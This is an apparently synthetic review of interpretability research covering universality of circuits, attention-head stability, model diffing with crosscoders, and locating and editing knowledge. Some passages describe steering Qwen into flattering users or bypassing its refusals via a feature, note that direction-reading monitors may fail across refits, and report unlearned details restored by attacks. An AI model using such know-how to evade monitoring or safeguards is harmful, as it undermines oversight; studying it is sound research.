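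Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave a model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They proposed that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second drink in the story, then looks back to retrieve the word.

Their test used a story that mentioned beer and then coffee, where the right answer was "coffee". They replaced its last-token vector with the one from another story, where the answer was "tea" and came first. If the copied vector contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contained only "the first drink", the model should output "beer", which is not the answer to either story. In Llama-3-70B, copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". This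 is strong evidence for the two steps and their order. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and chose all three models because they do the task well. The box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B similarly identifies a position before it retrieves an object, which suggests that this approach recurs in much larger models, although the tasks differ.

Some of these mechanisms are quite general. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads in Llama-70B that pick out the list items matching a description. The researchers gave the model one prompt asking for the fruit in a list and another asking for the vehicle in a different list, then copied the queries of selected heads from the first prompt into the second. The model then chose the fruit in the second list instead of the vehicle. Copying the queries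 of a single head often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers trained a mask to find a group of heads that worked together.

The heads identified using types of object redirected the answer in 86% of cases, and the same heads did so in 84% of cases for people's professions. They did worse for nationalities (50%) and the countries of landmarks (58%), and hardly worked for words that rhyme (4%).

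Sen Sharma and colleagues correctly located the heads that Llama-70B uses to filter a list when the question comes last, but these heads also had little effect when the question came before the list. The model then relies more on a second method, in which it checks each item as it reads it and stores the result with that item.

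## Do separately trained models and different architectures use the same mechanism?

Most attributions describe one trained model, and they apply to other models only if those models solve the task in the same way. The universality hypothesis is that they do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of it. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that common principles underlie the solutions but that each model applies them somewhat arbitrarily. If only the weak form is true, a circuit found in one model suggests what kind of mechanism to look for in another, but researchers still have to search for it.

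Small networks trained on known mathematics are useful for testing the hypothesis. Researchers can try every possible input and analyse the whole network, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, sums wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on this task represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles. On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 and 3 become 300 and 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same angle as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Researchers now call this procedure the Clock.

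Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second procedure, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For all pairs that add up to 1 modulo 12, such as 0 + 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3, the midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, so the researchers called it the Pizza.

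For addition modulo p, let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The two procedures give each candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest at the right answer, but the Pizza's extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

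The extra factor can also be used to tell the procedures apart. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one with constant attention weights. In the constant-attention model, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as expected from the Pizza procedure. When they isolated individual circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this model's outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula was the better fit for the standard model.

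They then trained models with different mixtures of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All the networks had perfect accuracy, so the switch could not be detected from their test scores.

Many networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy represented numbers in circles that met the researchers' standard. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12%. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circular structure as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition. The strict standard may explain part of the conflict, because a network with slightly imperfect circles would fail it. But Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and three-dimensional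 curves, and they left those solutions largely unexplained.

### Are they really different procedures?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks similarly combine partial information from several circles. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are neighbours on one circle, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the groups.

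The paper proves that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of circles in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks grew at about that rate. This supports weak universality, but at a very general level of description. According to the paper, quite different circuits could compute the clues. Sun and Toneva's analysis of equivalent interpretations implies that similarity between networks is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the description fits many possible networks.

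Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the supposed Clock networks use the same procedure as the Pizza networks. Their argument starts from an earlier finding that the input to each neuron in the first layer is roughly the sum of two waves, one for each number. If both waves have the same shift φ, the sum can be rewritten:

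cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ × [cos wa + cos wb] − sin φ × [sin wa + sin wb]

The brackets contain the sum of the two points' coordinates on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. All the neurons that use this circle therefore receive the same two summed coordinates in different proportions. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons need four dimensions, which is enough to keep both points separate.

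The researchers examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In each, they found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons. They report similar results across hundreds of circuits and conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the networks are alike at the stage where they combine the two numbers, but weaker evidence that they are alike throughout. Later steps can use the same information differently, and the outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured did differ. An MLP that received the two numbers' vectors side by side rather than summed also remained an exception, because it needed four dimensions of about equal importance.

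### Multiplying permutations

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a larger family of tasks. A group, in mathematics, is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as rotations or rearrangements of a list. Modular addition is a simple case. The researchers trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random starts for each combination, and proposed that all of them follow one procedure:

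1. Represent the inputs a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's.

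A group usually has several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations. Networks with the same design and training data learned different ones. The researchers trained 50 MLPs on rearrangements of five items, which have six non-trivial sets. Networks most often learned two of these, though some learned more, and none learned the largest. The sets they learned were not consistently the simplest or the ones that performed best for their size. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held and strong universality did not.

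*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six items and found a different procedure. In their account, the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 first. A neuron adds one number that depends on the first rearrangement to another that depends on the second. The two numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain coset, and the network identifies the answer by combining many such checks.

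If this account is right, a neuron's input matters mainly for whether it is zero. Stander and colleagues tested several consequences in 128 networks trained on five items:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the first number only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace the neuron's function with absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

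The last result is the most informative because the matrix account does not predict it. The original function sets negative inputs to zero, so a neuron outputs zero in half the cases in which the numbers fail to cancel. With absolute value, the neuron responds in all of them, and the networks improved without further training.

Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces in the matrix account. Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence therefore fits both procedures. Repeating the same analysis on more networks could not have shown which procedure they use, because the correlation would have appeared in all of them.

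In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts. They found that the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of learned vectors, a structure both earlier teams had missed. They tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the real network could differ from it, and works out how many answers must still be right.

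For rearrangements of five items, the calculation took a third as long as trying all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The other 55% may work differently, or the calculation may be too cautious for them. Until someone determines which, the evidence for a common procedure is strong only for the 45%.

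### Head types that recur in language models

Researchers have no comparable account of a whole language model, so they usually look for familiar types of attention head. Induction heads are the best-established type. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models both have them, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) cites them as a mechanism that recurs consistently across models and scales. Another familiar type is the successor head, which Tigges and colleagues followed through Pythia's training.

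Finding the same type of attention head in different models supports only weak universality. Researchers identify a type by testing for one behaviour, and heads that pass the test can serve different purposes. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit mark a name's position instead of predicting the next token. Copy suppression heads make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small but more likely in Pythia.

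### Training the same design again

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely attention heads match between separate training runs of the same design. The study trained 1,210 models across 26 designs: 24 small designs with two, four or eight layers, each trained 50 times from different random starts, and two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained five times.

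Because head numbers mean nothing across refits, the researchers looked for each head's best match. Let Aᵢ(p) be the table of attention weights that head i produces on prompt p:

similarity(i, j) = average over prompts of cosine[Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p)]

stability(i) = average over the other refits of the highest similarity(i, j), for heads j in the same layer

If a head's best matches in three other refits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its stability is 0.8.

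In one model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability also dropped in the middle layers of other designs, and it dropped further in models with more layers. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40 to 80% of the way through the network. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit are in this range, in the eighth and ninth of its 12 layers.

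The score compares where two heads attend, but not what information they copy or how it affects the answer, which a circuit analysis would also describe. Two heads could attend to the same name while one promotes it and the other suppresses it, as name movers and negative name movers do. A function could also survive in a refit but be spread over several heads, none of which closely matches the original.

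It is also unclear how high the score would be for unrelated heads. Attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads have some similarity, and choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises it further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than middle heads do. This makes a good match easier to find in those layers, which could explain part of the dip. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the 0.70 figure depends on prompt length as well as on the model.

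The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, substantially affected stability. Bali and colleagues trained matching models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay, a small reduction in every weight at each step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the deeper models and in all models without MLPs, while barely changing how well they predicted text. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, which fits the idea that unchecked weight growth makes refits diverge. Since most of these choices have little visible effect on performance, two developers could train equally good models whose heads differ considerably in stability.

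The residual stream appeared more stable across refits than the heads that write to it. This would help explain why refits behave alike even though their heads differ, but the comparison uses two different scales. The residual stream score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. CKA ignores rotations of the activation space, so it can be high even when the two models represent the same concept along different directions. A monitor that reads a particular direction could therefore fail in a refit with a high CKA score.

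Unstable heads also tended to matter more for prediction in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy. Tracing the indirect object task in the five refits of GPT-2 small would directly test circuit universality by showing whether each refit has heads that perform the same steps.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model by training it further. The heads and MLPs keep their positions, which makes the effect of the new objective easier to study.

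Kong and colleagues compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B, on four tasks. Models can solve the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks from the preceding text. In Countdown, the model must find a calculation that reaches a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8, so each choice has to fit the final result. In infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text before and after it.

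For each task, the researchers took 500 prompts that both models in a pair got right and used EAP-IG to select the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. They also calculated the average depth of the computation:

average depth = Σ l × Aₗ / Σ Aₗ

Here Aₗ is the total attribution score of the components in layer l. The table converts each overlap J into a number of shared edges, using 2,000 × J / (1 + J).

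| Task | Models | Overlap | Shared edges (of 1,000) | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
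| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old mechanism on the first two tasks and reorganises it on the other two. The overlaps alone do not support that division. Overlap is higher for infilling in the Qwen pair than for the indirect object task in either pair, and it is only 0.054 for Greater-Than in the LLaMA pair. Even the 324 edges shared on the indirect object task are less than a third of each set.

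The low numbers are not evidence of a complete replacement either, because 62 shared edges is far above chance. LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share fewer than one on average. The comparison still lacks a baseline for the overlap between repeated searches of the same model. The overlap also depends heavily on how the prompts are altered. Altering the indirect object sentences differently raised it from 0.193 to 0.390, or from 324 shared edges to 561.

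Depth separates the two groups better. The average depth moved 9 to 12 layers earlier on Countdown and infilling, 4 to 6 layers earlier on Greater-Than, and slightly later on the indirect object task. The order stayed the same when the researchers kept fewer edges. But in a separate test with two or four filling-in steps, infilling in the Qwen pair moved only about three layers earlier, less than Greater-Than did. That fits poorly with the ten-layer shift in the main results, so the evidence for a large shift is stronger for Countdown than for infilling.

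Ablation gives some support to both conclusions. Removing the edges shared on the indirect object task reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. This shows that the shared edges are important, but not that they carry the same information in both models. On Countdown, removing selected components from layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. This would show that the computation had moved to those layers only if removing the matching components from the autoregressive model did less damage.

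Some components changed even on the indirect object task, which Kong and colleagues describe as preserved. The researchers multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to see which words it promoted. In the autoregressive models, important components strongly promoted people's names. DiffuLLaMA largely kept this pattern, but some of Dream's most important components promoted other nouns, such as "Kremlin". Researchers may therefore need to recheck a role like "this head writes the name" even where many edges survive.

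Conversion changes the objective, the training data and the way the model produces answers. Kong and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the whole process rather than to diffusion alone.

### Models with different parts

Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a fixed-size internal state, which it updates at each token. Researchers can't use edge overlap or the stability score for heads to compare it with a transformer. They can still ask whether both models first identify the repeated name and then output the other one, but they have to find where each model stores that information before they can patch it.

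Similar behaviour does not show that two models use the same mechanism. Bali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues, which found that the behaviour of models based on Pythia, Mamba and RWKV (another alternative to the standard transformer) passes through consistent phases during training. But the Clock and Pizza networks had the same accuracy, and researchers still had to examine their internals to find out whether they used the same procedure.

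A crosscoder can compare models without matching their parts, since it gives each shared feature a separate direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one on models with different architectures. They trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching stretches of text. It explained 81.7% of the variance.

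The researchers reserved 5% of the crosscoder's features for one model or the other, so that those features could not help reconstruct both. They chose the 5% before training, so it does not show that the models share 95% of their concepts. A crosscoder without reserved features explained the same share of the variance.

To test whether the shared features really correspond, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a direction from Llama to Qwen:

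1. Find a direction in Llama that makes it flatter the user, without using the crosscoder.
2. Find the shared features whose Llama directions are closest to it.
3. Average the Qwen directions of those features, giving more weight to the closer ones.
4. Add the result to Qwen's activations.

Qwen then flattered the user in much the same way. The original direction's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the dictionary was 0.38, so it was not just one of those features. The transfer is good evidence that a shared dictionary can translate between the two models' representations of some behaviour, but it does not show that the same steps determine when each model flatters.

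The reserved features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. The corresponding intervention had almost no effect on Llama. A reserved feature in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to one model reflects a difference in representation and does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

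Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in five out of five runs and the American one in four. These runs varied the crosscoder's random initialization or the share of reserved features, but used the same Llama and Qwen models. They therefore test whether the method reliably finds these features, not whether Qwen would develop the party-alignment feature again if it were retrained.

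The researchers found a similar party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The DeepSeek model is not independent of Qwen, which weakens this as evidence for universality. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training Qwen3-8B's base model on reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model. The feature could come from the shared base model, the larger model's reasoning, or both. Looking for the feature in the base model would help distinguish these possibilities.

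## Does knowing where a capability sits help to change it or keep it in place?

A developer who knows which component is responsible for a capability can try to change the capability by changing that component. For example, they might correct a factual error by editing the weights that store it, or teach a skill by training only the parts that perform it. Both methods require that the attribution is right and that the located part is a good place to intervene. Researchers have tested the second requirement most thoroughly on factual knowledge.

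### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They corrupted the original prompt, rather than using a second one, by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject, such as "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then restored the clean activation at one token and one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

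Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

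To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which contains what the model recalls. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME averages the key over 50 short texts that end with the subject's name, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix:

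W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

If we multiply both sides by k\*, the denominator cancels and the right side becomes Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edited matrix maps the old key to the new value. C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially all of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same area that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence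 that they had correctly located the facts.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the possible rise:

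rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The correlation between how strongly tracing places a fact in layer 6 and how well an edit to that layer works was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

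ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

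The two studies are compatible. Average tracing effects and average edit success can both peak in the middle of a network even if the trace for an individual fact does not show where to edit it. In GPT-J, many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, and ROME could still rewrite them by editing layer 6.

### Why tracing and editing disagree

Tracing may give unreliable locations. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are isolated examples, but they suggest that a trace for one prompt cannot identify a single layer. Further training can also change the location. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning moved the peak of the trace in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

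However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing, gradient-based attribution and disabling MLPs all identified the same layers and tokens in two diffusion models. Tracing may therefore be noisy for a single prompt but roughly right on average.

Hase and colleagues prefer another explanation, that tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model produces an answer, whereas editing depends on which weights could change that answer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The results from the two diffusion models fit this explanation. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only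 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing had picked out. The 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues, since it compares layers with each other and their test compared facts within a layer.

Facts may also be spread over several layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. The traces for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2–4, while those for particular instances of it peaked in layers 13–15, and the proposed method edits both ranges. This is a good reason to edit more than one place, but it does not explain the 2023 result. Tracing predicted editing success no better when Hase and colleagues edited five adjacent layers at once, or when they repeated the analysis on facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

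A later paper, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), does report a benefit from tracing. In Gemma 3, editing the layers that tracing selected scored 75.0% on a fine-grained test of generalisation, compared with 70.9% for editing the last three layers. The gains on the main measures were less than half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, and a fixed set of early-to-middle layers would have been a fairer comparison.

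### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence of where a capability sits. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method had chosen 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, while the same change to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

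But the comparison depended on how good the edit was. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets were often as good as the located set, and both did about as well as an edit to every head. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five worked equally well on their own, and the original method would have chosen none of them. This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a small edit can control a behaviour from a place with no special connection to it.

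A better test needs a model in which the true location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by training invented personal details into chosen weights. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text updated every weight. If they had used an attribution method to define the true location, the test would have shown only whether two methods agree.

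Boglioni and colleagues then applied existing unlearning methods, which try to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, to three of the groups. The methods stopped the model from giving out the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure resisted the same attacks.

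Location therefore seems to matter more for removing knowledge than for overriding it. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as erased if the model became unlikely to state it, and an edit almost anywhere can achieve that. Removing the stored information requires changing the weights that contain it. Knowing the location may help less in ordinary models, where training does not confine a fact to its own small set of weights.

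### Locating a skill before the model has it

A further problem is that a model may not yet have the skill that fine-tuning is meant to teach. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that this undermines the usual practice of finding the parts responsible for a task and then training only those. If the model cannot do the task, attribution can find only the parts that produce its current responses to the prompts, such as the arithmetic circuits that faithfully reproduced Pythia's wrong answers. A developer who trains those parts and freezes the rest may freeze the parts that the new skill needs.

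Chen and colleagues try to estimate which parts will matter after fine-tuning. They start from a gradient-based score like the one EAP gives to edges. Let E(θ) be that score for one part when the model has weights θ. The gradient of this score with respect to the weights, S(θ) = ∇E(θ), gives the rate at which the part's importance would change as training changes the weights. Multiplying that rate by the expected weight change gives the expected change in importance:

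E(after tuning) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Δθ is a small step in the direction training first moves the weights, and multiplying it by K scales it to the length of a full training run. Since S changes during training, the formula averages its values at the start and at the projected end. Suppose a part scores 0.2 now, and one small step would add 0.01 to its score at the start of training and 0.03 at the end. If K is 20, the estimate is 0.2 + ½(0.01 + 0.03) × 20 = 0.6. A part that looks unimportant now could therefore rank near the top.

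To obtain Δθ, the researchers fine-tune the model on 1% of the training data for one epoch, at 1% of the normal learning rate, which they call probing. Probing with 10% of the data gave worse estimates, and probing with only one or two examples gave erratic ones. Nobody knows the right K in advance, so they average the results for ten random values of K from a range that depends on the task.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B in two ways. In the first, they trained only the 20% of individual weights with the highest scores. In the second, they trained low-rank (LoRA) corrections throughout the model and gave higher ranks to the more important matrices. The table shows accuracy after tuning.

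| How the parts were chosen | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, matrices | Arithmetic, matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Attribution before tuning | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Attribution after the probe | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Estimated later attribution | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

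Attribution before tuning was no better than random choice on logic, but beat it on arithmetic by 12 points for weights and 7 for matrices. Repeating the attribution after the probe's brief training closed 73% of the gap between the pre-tuning locations and the full method for weights, and nearly all of it for matrices. The formula mattered more on harder arithmetic, with up to seven digits or six steps, where both simpler approaches got much worse.

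The gains are harder to judge for two reasons. The shared training settings probably suited full fine-tuning badly, since training every weight reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, far below training a random fifth of them. On language understanding, the differences were small, and Chen and colleagues report scores for their own method that differ by ten points between two tables. CircuitLoRA, which also looks ahead by fine-tuning once before it chooses layers, came close, with 98.6% on arithmetic.

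Better accuracy does not show that the method predicted the eventual mechanism, so the researchers also compared their 50 top-ranked components with those of a fully fine-tuned model. They report that their estimates came closer to the fine-tuned model's than attribution before tuning or after the probe did. But they ran the detailed comparison of rankings on indirect object sentences, which even GPT-2 small handles well without fine-tuning. A skill that Mistral lacked would have been a harder and more relevant test.

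### Training the circuit for a skill the model already has

Locating the relevant components before training should work better when the model can already do something close to the new task. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which could already judge whether Indonesian text was positive or negative. They wanted it to do the same in four related languages, with only 25 to 100 examples in each language. They located the attention heads responsible in Indonesian, on average 63 of the model's 512, and trained only those heads and the normalisation layers. They call this method Circuit-Targeted Supervised Fine-Tuning.

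The table gives accuracy on the new languages and on three Indonesian tasks that the model should not forget.

| Parts trained | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 50.3% | 73.0% | 41.1% | 48.5% |
| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |

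Training only the circuit scored less than a point lower on the new languages than training all the weights, and it avoided a collapse on the other tasks. But training random heads outside the circuit worked almost as well. It scored about 4 points lower on emotion and 5 points lower on topic, but preserved Indonesian sentiment performance slightly better. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods did equally well on sentiment in both the old and new languages, while the circuit did better on emotion and the random heads did better on topic. Much of the protection against forgetting therefore comes from training a small number of heads, regardless of which ones.

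Disabling the circuit reduced Indonesian accuracy by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for the random heads, so the circuit had been identified correctly. But heads outside it could also learn the new version of the task, which is close to what Hase and colleagues found for facts. Nur'aini and colleagues describe this as the difference between editing a mechanism and recruiting spare capacity. Choosing random heads from outside the circuit still requires finding the circuit first.

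They agree with Chen and colleagues about skills that the model lacks. Their method can adapt an existing skill but cannot be expected to create a new one. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 1-billion-parameter Llama stayed near chance in some settings even after preparatory training, and tuning a few heads could not reliably build the ability.

### Training models to have compact circuits

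Knowing where a capability sits is more useful when different capabilities occupy different parts of the model. Whole heads and MLPs often don't separate them, because the circuits for different tasks overlap so much. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Under all three methods tested, models with more separate representations could forget the target knowledge with less damage to the rest. Training affects this separation even when nobody intends it to. Weight decay, for example, makes heads more consistent between refits. Several groups have also tried to control it deliberately.

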